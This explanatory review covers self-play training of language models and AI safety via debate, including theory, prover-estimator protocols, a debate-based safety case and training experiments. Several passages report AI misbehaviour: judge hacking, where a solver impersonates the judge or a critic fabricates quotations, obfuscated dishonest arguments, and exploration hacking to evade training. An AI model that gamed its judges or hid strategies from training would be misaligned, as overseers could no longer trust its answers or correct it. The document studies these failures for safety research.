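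R-Diverse adds a memory of questions from all earlier rounds and penalises new ones that resemble them. It compares the reasoning behind two questions by first having a model translate each into a short program. The solver also practises on some old questions. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the mathematics average rose in every round, reaching 52.6% after five. Without the memory penalty and the old questions, the average reached only 49.6%.

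Li and colleagues describe the repetition as cycling, but it may not be a strategic cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. In a strategic cycle, R-Zero's later solvers would do worse on earlier questions they had once mastered. The Challenger's questions varied little throughout, so it may just have settled on a narrow range. Testing R-Zero's solvers on the questions from every round, as Li and colleagues did for R-Diverse, would help show which explanation is right.

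Running code would not prevent either problem, because a program that the solver has already seen many times still runs and has a correct answer.

### Running out of things to learn

Even in Pu and colleagues' best-protected run, with the gate on and both rewards grounded, the model stopped improving at about step 440. It had learned quickly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly from stored tasks. In a similar run with the gate on, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the training pool by the end. When they loosened the gate after 150 steps of strict screening, letting in 5% of the invalid programs, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% under the strict gate.

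Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, looked for a way to notice such a plateau early. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how much harder it finds the next round's text to predict:

information gain = average cost of the new text − average cost of the old text.

The loss on a text is the average of −log p over its tokens (words or parts of words), where p is the probability the small model assigned to each token. If the small model fits the old round perfectly, the gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rounds plus the change in how varied the text is. If the new round's text has the same distribution as the old round's, the gain is zero.

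In a 15-round run of R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The solver's answers also became more alike. In eight attempts at each problem, it went from finding an average of 2.6 different correct solutions to finding 1.4.

Wang and colleagues saw the same rise, plateau and decline in all six methods they tested, including Absolute Zero and R-Diverse. R-Diverse had improved through all five rounds of its original experiment, so its memory seems to have delayed the decline rather than prevented it. Absolute Zero declined even though it checks its tasks and answers by running code, which keeps the answers correct but doesn't supply new material.

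Stopping once the gain had stayed low for two rounds raised the average accuracy of the six methods from 39.0% to 46.3%. That was within a point of what a developer could have achieved by using the test answers to pick the best checkpoint. The rule prevents the decline but cannot get a model past the plateau. To get past it, Wang and colleagues added problems from outside the loop, which improved their own method by another 2.1 points on mathematics.

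The measure compares each round only with the one before, so a run that cycled through three very different kinds of question would show a high gain forever, even if it made no progress. Random text would also score well because it is hard to predict, even though a model has nothing to learn from it.

### When every attempt fails

A task can be new, valid and correctly marked and still teach the solver nothing because it is too hard or too easy. If the solver has a 1% chance of success on each of 16 attempts, all 16 will fail about 85% of the time. Every attempt then gets the same reward, so a training method that compares their rewards gets no signal. The same problem arises when the solver has a 99% chance of success, because all 16 attempts will usually succeed.

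Running the code can reveal the gap by showing that every answer was wrong, but it cannot close the gap. Absolute Zero's proposer reward is meant to close it by giving zero reward for tasks that the solver always fails or always solves. This works as long as the proposer sometimes writes a task that the solver solves only some of the time. If the solver always fails every task, the proposer's rewards are also all zero, and they give no information about how to change the tasks.

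Self-play in games avoids a gap in skill because the two sides are always evenly matched. The attackers trained against KataGo were much weaker than it at first, so they had to start by playing against a weak early checkpoint.

### Steady gains from no human data

The methods so far start from language models already trained on a large part of the internet, so it is hard to tell how much self-play teaches them and how much it brings out abilities they already have. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed this doubt by starting with two randomly initialized networks. A generator writes programs in a very simple programming language, and a learner tries to predict their output one byte at a time. Every program in the language runs and produces an output of limited length, so there are no invalid tasks to screen out.

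At first, Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. The flaw is that a program can make its output as hard as it likes by adding random bytes. They instead reward programs that push the learner further in a direction in which it has already been learning:

reward = | g · (θ_half − θ_now) |.

Here g is the gradient, the change in the learner's weights that would raise its prediction error on this output fastest. θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_half is its weights from halfway through the run so far. The full formula also scales each weight's contribution by the size of the training steps. Output that the learner has mastered gets little reward because its gradient is close to zero. Random bytes also get little reward because their gradient, though large, mostly points in directions unrelated to what the learner has been learning.

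By round 512, the generator had found programs that print recognisable sequences, such as the Fibonacci numbers. Random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find them. To check that the generator was improving, Cowsik and colleagues trained new learners from scratch on fixed amounts of its output. Learners trained on programs from later in the run predicted real text, audio and images better than those trained on earlier programs, although none had trained on any such data.

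The main learners also got better at predicting text, images, speech, music and DNA as the researchers spent more computing power. Their error followed a power law,

error = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the computing power and E, A and α are constants fitted to each type of data. Learning from randomly sampled programs improved much more slowly. A hand-designed source of artificial grammar did better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

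These curves are weaker evidence of steady progress than they look. They include only models that beat every other model using the same computing power or less, so they cannot rise, even if individual runs stalled or got worse. The test with new learners doesn't have this problem. The researchers also used real web text and DNA to choose training settings, though never to train the models.

All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the gains would continue at the size of today's language models. Self-play of this kind can teach general patterns, such as copying, counting and recursion, but facts about the world have to come from outside, however much computing power is used.

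## What debate needs from self-play in theory

A computer can check a short program by running it, but not a long research plan or a disputed legal argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on such questions. Two debaters argue in front of a human judge who could not find the answer alone, and the judge's verdict supplies the reward.

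### The debate game

A debate has four steps:

1. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge decides who won, for example by asking who said the most useful true thing.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and self-play trains both sides on the result.

Once training is over, the system can simply state its answer without holding a debate.

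Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or weather, because each side picks the point it considers decisive. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

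The debate proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium and self-play like AlphaZero's can find an approximate equilibrium. They describe the claim about lying as an empirical one, which may hold in some settings but not others.

### What perfect debaters could prove

A polynomial-time judge is one whose working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With one statement from a debater, such a judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that passes my check?" If an opponent may reply, the question becomes "is there an x that no reply y can defeat?" A longer debate adds more alternating steps:

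there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that the judge accepts.

When the number of statements can also grow polynomially, these questions make up PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues conclude that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer.

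For example, Alice might claim to know how many primes there are below 2^100 and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob points to that half. They keep halving the range, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single number out of about 10^30. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

This only works if Bob knows which half contains the error. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and gives no practical way to find a perfect debate strategy, just as knowing that chess has a perfect strategy gives no practical way to find it.

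An early experiment by Irving and colleagues has the same limit. Two debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a neural network acting as judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. The debaters were not trained but chose pixels by a search that could consult the judge freely, so the result shows what strong play achieves in this game, not whether training would produce it.

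### From an honest equilibrium to an honest model

Even if honesty wins at equilibrium, a trained model is honest only if several other premises hold:

| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts favour true answers | Judges share a bias that debaters can exploit |
| Debaters answer honestly at equilibrium | Some false arguments are too hard to refute |
| Play close to equilibrium is also mostly honest | Lying costs so little that small errors in play allow it |
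| Debaters of realistic size can play close to equilibrium | Honest play needs too much computation |
| Training brings the debaters close to equilibrium | They cycle, or stop improving against a weak opponent |
| The deployed checkpoint plays the equilibrium strategy | Only the average over the run is close to equilibrium |
| The model behaves in use as it did in training | New situations change its behaviour |

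The premises about training and the deployed checkpoint depend on convergence, but most of the theory of debate concerns the earlier premises. For instance, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that in certain protocols the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even when its computing time is limited. The paper offers this result as a justification for training by self-play, but the proof shows only that a good honest strategy exists, not that training will find it.

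Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should settle on optimal play, and they described a way it could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither of them lies, they forget how to expose lies. Then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

Self-play can cycle even if the best strategy never loses on average, as when a debater is honest and can expose lies. Against an honest opponent, that debater does no better than one that has lost the ability to expose lies, so the rewards do nothing to preserve the skill. Mixing in old opponents can help. If one training game in twenty is against an earlier liar, a debater that forgets how to expose lies will lose games. Irving and colleagues mention this remedy, but note that it isn't guaranteed to work and that later versions of AlphaGo did without it.

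If debaters have unlimited computing power, a debate with alternating statements and a predictable judge has a pure strategy that is safe against every opponent, as chess does. Real debaters have limited computing power, and Irving and colleagues point out that this can make the game behave like one with hidden information. Debaters also communicate, so the proof that Go has enormous cycles of strategies suggests that debate has them too, although debaters who try to win may never encounter them.

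### A cycle through three styles

An invented example shows what cycling could do to the answers. Suppose debaters can make a plain case for the true answer, make an elaborate case for a false one, or quibble about the other side's wording. The judge awards wins as follows:

| Win rate of | against true case | against false case | against quibbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true case | 50% | 60% | 45% |
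| Elaborate false case | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Quibbling | 55% | 30% | 50% |

The true case always beats the false case. But the best response to the true case is quibbling, the best response to quibbling is the false case, and the best response to the false case is the true case. Self-play with best responses therefore cycles through all three.

In a cycle of three, each style's share of the equilibrium is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The false case beats quibbling by 40 points, quibbling beats the true case by 10, and the true case beats the false one by 20. The equilibrium therefore uses the true case 4/7 of the time (57%), the false case 1/7 (14%) and quibbling 2/7 (29%). A no-regret rule would bring the average strategy close to this mix, but the latest checkpoint could still always argue for the false answer.

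Choosing the checkpoint with the highest average win rate doesn't solve the problem, because the developer would deploy the false case. Across all three opponents, the false case wins an average of 53% of its debates, the true case 52% and quibbling 45%.

Exploitability is a better guide in this example. At worst, the true case loses 55 to 45, the false case 60 to 40, and quibbling 70 to 30, so the true case is the least exploitable. But if quibbling beat the true case 65 to 35, the false case would be the least exploitable, even though it would still lose to the true case.

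### Cycles that change the answer and cycles that don't

The harm from the cycle also depends on which answer the quibbler gives. The equilibrium mix is right 86% of the time if the quibbler gives the true answer, but only 57% of the time if it gives the false one.

Some cycles might change the arguments without changing the answer. Debaters could move from short arguments to detailed ones, then to arguments full of quotations, and back to short ones. This would waste training but wouldn't harm users who read only the answer.

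A cross-play matrix can't distinguish the two kinds of cycle because it records only who won. Developers would also have to give every checkpoint the same questions and compare the answers. If the answers stay the same while the winners rotate, only the style is changing, though the answers could still be wrong. If the checkpoints give contradictory answers, at least one answer must be wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

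Debate can also fail at equilibrium, in which case convergence would make things worse. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a problem that had come up in debates between people. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the mistake.

Suppose the debate is about whether a number is prime, and the number is the product of two huge primes. Alice says it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number is not prime, so at least one of her claims must be false. But finding out which one would mean factoring the number, which no known method on an ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time, so Bob has to guess. If there are six rounds and Alice divides the remaining range into ten in each, his guesses lead to a particular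 factor about once in a million debates.

In the example of counting primes, Bob didn't have to guess because he had unlimited computing power. Realistic debaters don't, so the lie takes little computation to tell but a great deal to refute. Training would almost never reward Bob for exposing it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, suspect that training may push debaters towards such arguments in some settings.

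The doubly-efficient protocol avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps a human can check. The judge still has to check very little, but the debaters can no longer save work by spelling out only the small part in dispute.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol gives the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks the argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

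1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability for each answer. Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability Bob gave hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply a different probability for the main claim, Alice gains if she named the direction of the change correctly and loses if she got it wrong.
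5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

Bob always loses what Alice gains. He no longer has to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. If Alice offers ten subclaims and one is false, Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know which one is false either, the subclaim she picks is true 90% of the time, so Bob's estimate is right on average and Alice earns nothing by calling it too high or too low.

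But Bob could say the same when all ten subclaims are true, and he would then be completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim. The protocol compensates by increasing the rewards from round to round, and how much they must increase depends on how stable the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

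A proof that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10. Evidence from many sources can be more stable. If two thirds of the studies on a drug show that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability differently in an earlier version, which led to an error in the main theorem. The 2026 version corrects the error.

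The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round. For an argument with ten subclaims, ρ = 10 and a single round of splitting, Alice's average payoffs are:

| Alice's argument | Bob's estimates | First reward | Later rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Everything is true | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Honest | One subclaim is false | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Contains a hidden flaw | One subclaim is false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
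| Contains a hidden flaw | Everything is true | 0.01 | Up to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.11 |

Alice earns at least 0.01 if she is honest, whatever Bob does, but nothing if she is dishonest and Bob is skilled. If the honest argument is unstable, Alice may be unable to win with it. The protocol then fails to give a useful answer, but a skilled Bob can still defeat false arguments.

### How close to equilibrium is close enough?

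The main guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds. Alice commits first because the proof can construct a good Bob only once her strategy is fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against something close to a best response.

This could stop some cycles. In the three-style example, a debater who had to commit to one style, knowing the opponent would choose the best reply, would pick the true case. But if quibbling beat the true case 65 to 35, the debater would pick the false case.

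The theorem also covers approximate equilibria. Suppose that, on nearly all questions, Alice can answer all of her own subclaims and her arguments are stable. If neither side can gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy, where d is the number of rounds of splitting, then Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

This is a demanding condition. With ρ = 4, three rounds of splitting and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers if neither side can gain 0.00004, in a game where the last round alone can be worth 1. CFR+ left an exploitability of 0.0016 in phantom noughts and crosses. Debate is too different for an exact comparison, but if each debater could still gain 0.0016, the proof would no longer rule out wrong answers to 80% of the questions. Actual play might be much more honest than this worst case, but the theorem would not guarantee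 it.

### Can the prover's payoff show that training worked?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers can use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. An honest Alice with stable arguments gets at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, and a dishonest one gets less.

The first part is true against every Bob, but the second is true only if Bob is good. In the last row of the payoff table, Bob is badly trained and believes everything, so Alice earns at least as much with a hidden flaw as an honest Alice earns against an honest Bob. A low payoff is therefore a sign that something has gone wrong, but a high payoff may only mean that Bob is weak. If training has reached an approximate equilibrium, Bob is good enough by definition, but developers need evidence other than the payoff that it has reached one.

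The theory also doesn't explain how to train a good Bob. The proof constructs Bob by gradient descent, but each step needs the true answers, which are unavailable for hard questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure cannot be run. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists and gives an upper limit on how large Bob has to be. That limit grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, this factor is more than a billion.

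In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) construct an extreme case of a weak opponent. Their debaters don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from the verdicts. A proposer chooses one of two answers to a question and one of two arguments. The sound argument always leads the judge to the true answer. If the proposer chooses the unsound argument, the verdict depends on the responder's reply.

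The proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and drops any that loses. If the responder always replies in the proposer's favour, a proposer that starts with the false answer and the unsound argument wins every debate, so it keeps giving that answer. A quarter of runs start this way, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong. Yet the proposer loses an average of at most 1.5 debates per run, however long the run.

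That responder, though it seems absurd, is optimal if the aim is to do as well as possible in the worst case, where the proposer always uses the sound argument and every responder loses every time. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the responder's avoidable losses, which are those in debates where the proposer lacked the true answer, an irrefutable case, or both. The number of wrong answers is then at most the proposer's losses plus the responder's avoidable losses. Ordinary reinforcement learning might well avoid this failure, since a responder who disputed the unsound argument even once would win and learn from it, but a responder who never disputed it would not get that chance.

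### Learning in a game made of sentences

Learning rules such as multiplicative weights keep a score for every strategy, which is impossible when a strategy can be any sentence. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that each debater has an oracle, a procedure that finds the best response to everything the opponent has said so far.

Exact best responses alone do not guarantee low regret. If there are N possible statements, an efficient method that relies on them can have regret of order √N. Adding random noise to the payoffs before choosing the best response reduces the regret per round to about √(ln N / T) after T rounds. For 2^100 possible statements, √N is about 10^15, but with noise, about 7,000 rounds would reduce the regret per round to roughly 0.1, ignoring constant factors. If both debaters learn this way, their average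 play approaches equilibrium.

The result assumes that the oracle always finds the best response and that each call takes one unit of time. For a language model, each call would be a training run that might fail. The guarantee also applies to average play, so the deployed checkpoint could still be bad.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding noise to debates between copies of GPT-3.5 on 100 reading questions. The best of three variants made the judge significantly more likely to choose the correct answer (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). This is weak evidence because they tried several variants, and it does not show whether training would converge because they did not train the debaters.

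Lechner and colleagues question whether debaters should compete at all. In one of their examples, opponents who minimise regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But the example assumes that the cooperating debaters' goal is to find the truth, and debate is supposed to work without that assumption. Irving and colleagues had considered but rejected rewarding both debaters for honesty, because the two could agree on lies that sound consistent.

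A second result by Lechner and colleagues concerns unreliable judges. Suppose that with a perfect judge, cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes while learning the answers. In some cases, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. By comparison, a learner who is shown the correct answer after each round, except for k false ones, makes only about k mistakes over a long run. If d is large, even a judge who is rarely wrong could cause frequent errors.

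### Convergence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and then delivers a paper. The argument has four main claims:

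1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued debate training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The evidence for the first claim is thin. Buhl and colleagues would treat diminishing returns from further training as a sign that training has converged. But an agent that moves in small steps round the disc game also gains very little from each update, and it never converges. As evidence that training can find the global equilibrium in a reasonable time, they note that efficient methods exist for Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table. They call this evidence weak because debate is not such a game.

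Buhl and colleagues have a hunch that the most important obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The researchers say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

Among other checks, they suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. This also tests whether Bob was too weak, much like training an attacker against a frozen KataGo. Since new attackers succeeded against KataGo where old ones failed, developers should train several new Bobs from different starting points.

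Continued training during use makes convergence matter even more. If the debaters are cycling, each update moves the deployed agent further round the cycle. Buhl and colleagues use the error rate to estimate how many bad actions the agent could take in one run in the data centre. In the three-style example, the false case makes up only 14% of the equilibrium mix, but in fictitious play each strategy lasts longer and longer before the next one replaces it. If the false case lasted for a whole 12-hour run, the agent could argue for false answers the entire time while its long-term average still looked acceptable.

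## Debate in training: the experiments

The theory of debate does not establish whether training would bring two debaters close to an equilibrium. A few research groups have now trained language models to debate, using questions with known answers so they could check whether the winning debaters were also right.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The first clearly positive result came from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). Two copies of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, debated multiple-choice questions about short stories. One copy had to defend the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the whole story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts, saw only the parts of the story they quoted.

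The model first learned from existing debate transcripts. It then wrote pairs of alternative speeches for the same point in a debate and learned to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the side it argued for. After two rounds of this, the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions had risen by about 4 percentage points. In a tournament between checkpoints, the model's estimated win rate against an average opponent rose from 31% to 67%. The finished model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, so it had not cycled back to where it began, though two rounds left little time for a longer cycle to appear.

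For comparison, the researchers trained a "consultant", a model that argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. After this training, the judge accepted the consultant's side in 50% of cases, up from 36%, but was no more accurate than before.

The results suggest that the debaters' rebuttals don't explain the difference. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates, averaged over all checkpoints, and 75% of the time when it read two consultants arguing for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Debates without replies did as well as those with them. Training did change the use of evidence, as the finished debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the starting version.

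The debaters' skills also carried over to a judge they had not trained with. Their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned tricks that work on the original judge but not on others.

Arnesen and colleagues assigned the sides, so their debaters never learned which answer to give. The experiment measures whether debates inform a judge, but developers also need to know whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

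### Choosing an answer and defending it

Kenton and colleagues tested this in the debate version of their mathematics experiment. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, writing a solution as Alice and a critique of it as Bob. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Bob lost reward if his critique exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but neither player's private reasoning had a length limit.

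The judge stayed frozen and could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might when an older one supervises it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Checked answers | 77.3% |

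Debate closed about 45% of the gap between an unaided judge and an answer key. The gain at the peak is small and less certain than the statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also had only one run with checked answers.

After peaking, accuracy declined in the baseline, where the judge read only the solution, but stayed near its highest level with debate. This difference matters more than the 2-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

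The transcripts help explain why the baseline declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained passages in which she impersonated the judge or an imaginary Bob. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice was judge hacking, which means winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors. She did not develop these habits when she faced a real Bob, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

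Competition alone did not stop the model from hacking the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. The model learned to hack this judge even faster than in the baseline. A judge can compare two competing solutions, but neither solution includes a critique of the other.

The rewards also outweighed the players' instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower, but training brought it to a similar peak. They told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and he often did early in training, but later he rarely conceded because agreeing with Alice reduced his reward. Overcoming a prompt is a fairly mild test, however, because a model that had acquired a bad goal through training might be harder to correct.

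### Did the debaters cycle?

To see whether Alice and Bob were improving, Kenton and colleagues built a narrow cross-play matrix for one of the debate runs. They tested each checkpoint against the opponent from the same point in training and against opponents from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later.

Bob improved against a fixed Alice for roughly the first 25% of training, and Alice improved against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through. After that, neither side showed consistent gains, and the win rates became fairly stable. Accuracy on the test problems levelled off at about the same time as Alice's win rates, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

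In a strong cycle, each new version would keep beating the one before, so the lack of further gains is some evidence against a strong cycle. But comparing neighbouring checkpoints can miss a weak, slow one. Suppose the debaters moved round a circle once per run, as agents do in the disc game, and the best counter to any strategy gained 10 percentage points. Checkpoints 5% of the run apart would be 18 degrees apart on the circle, so the newer one would gain only about 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise. If the checkpoints were a quarter of the run apart, it would gain the full 10. Playing every version of Alice against every version of Bob would settle this, and it would take far less computing power than the training did.

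Nobody has trained a fresh Bob against the finished Alice either, which is the kind of test that exposed KataGo's defender.

Bob may also have stopped improving for a reason unrelated to equilibrium. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze a set of solutions and rewarded Bob based on the correct answers. He learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. So Bob could learn to recognise errors that he struggled to get the judge to accept. The stable win rates could mean that Alice had few weaknesses left, or that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade for Bob to be rewarded for finding them.

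### When the critic hacks the judge

The word limits were essential. In trial runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the players.

Bob has an advantage because he writes his critique after seeing the solution, while Alice has to prepare for any attack. Even with the limits, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" mistakes.

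Kenton and colleagues argue that Bob's honesty matters little in itself. Developers would deploy only Alice's first answer and discard the critiques, so Bob may lie as long as his attacks make her answers better. This works only if his attacks succeed more often against wrong answers than against right ones. If he wins every time, none of Alice's attempts earn a reward, and she can't learn which was best.

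A 150-word limit that stops Bob, the critic, from overwhelming the judge may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critic did hack the judge. The solver's accuracy on mathematics problems rose during training. But the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, correct or not, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

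The solver kept improving while its judge got worse, which is possible as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one still gets five times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Training compares several attempts at the same problem, so it still favours the correct ones. But the signal is weak. With four correct and four wrong attempts, this judge would reject all eight about 60% of the time, and the solver would learn nothing from that problem.

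Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two experiments to the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of the problems and a judge that could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The length of the critiques may also matter, since those in the experiment by Wells and colleagues could run to several hundred words. No experiment has yet separated these explanations, and the curves Wells and colleagues reported came from a single random seed.

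In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations and accuse Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could give a rebuttal, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge had been without one. The rebuttal made no difference with the stronger judge, whose verdicts had already been reliable.

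Another possible defence is to use more than one judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests panels of judges and notes that a varied panel might reduce the risk from a single judge's systematic errors. It calls the results of Kenton and colleagues promising but describes judge exploitation as an open problem.

### A prover that barely moved

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report a much more negative result. They trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate, in which an estimator assigns probabilities to a prover's subclaims. The questions came from the same collection of reading problems that Arnesen and colleagues used. Larger commercial models checked the simplest claims at the end of each debate.

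Both players started from Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the estimator learned to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the true labels. The prover updated only every fifth round.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives are structurally mismatched with what gradient-based training can learn. They say the players converged to strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information.

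Their measurements do not support such a strong conclusion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prover and its starting version stayed almost flat, which means that training had hardly changed it. The prover was updated only every fifth round, so at most 20 times. A prover that still behaves like its starting model has not converged to a bad equilibrium, and we can infer little from its failure about where longer training would lead.

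The game was also not zero-sum, unlike the one in the theory, where the estimator loses exactly what the prover gains. Here the estimator learned directly from labelled subclaims, so even successful training would not have shown that the original protocol's incentives work.

Guan and Hou also tried models with three and eight billion parameters and again saw no clear improvement. But the largest run completed only 120 rounds in four days. The protocol also cannot reward good arguments if the prover never produces them, and in a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In the same debate, the estimator put nearly every probability close to 50%.

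The experiment shows that small models do not easily learn this kind of debate from a short run with noisy rewards. Guan and Hou list the models' size, the shallow debates and the lack of training in splitting claims among the likely causes. These explanations fit the evidence better than a structural failure does. They recommend making the labels reliable and training the estimator separately before the two players learn together.

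### Separating the pressures

When all the players learn at once, it is hard to tell which one causes an improvement or a failure. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, separated their effects without training any models. It used best-of-n selection, which generates n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. The researchers could change n separately for the solver, the critic and the solver's rebuttal, and so control how strongly each was optimized.

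For each problem, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each problem took about 52,500 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and cost around $500, so the main experiments covered only 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. A weaker model judged the results.

With no critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critic prevented this decline, but choosing the most damaging critique instead of a random one made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Rebuttals helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the formal proofs, and choosing the best rebuttal also added little.

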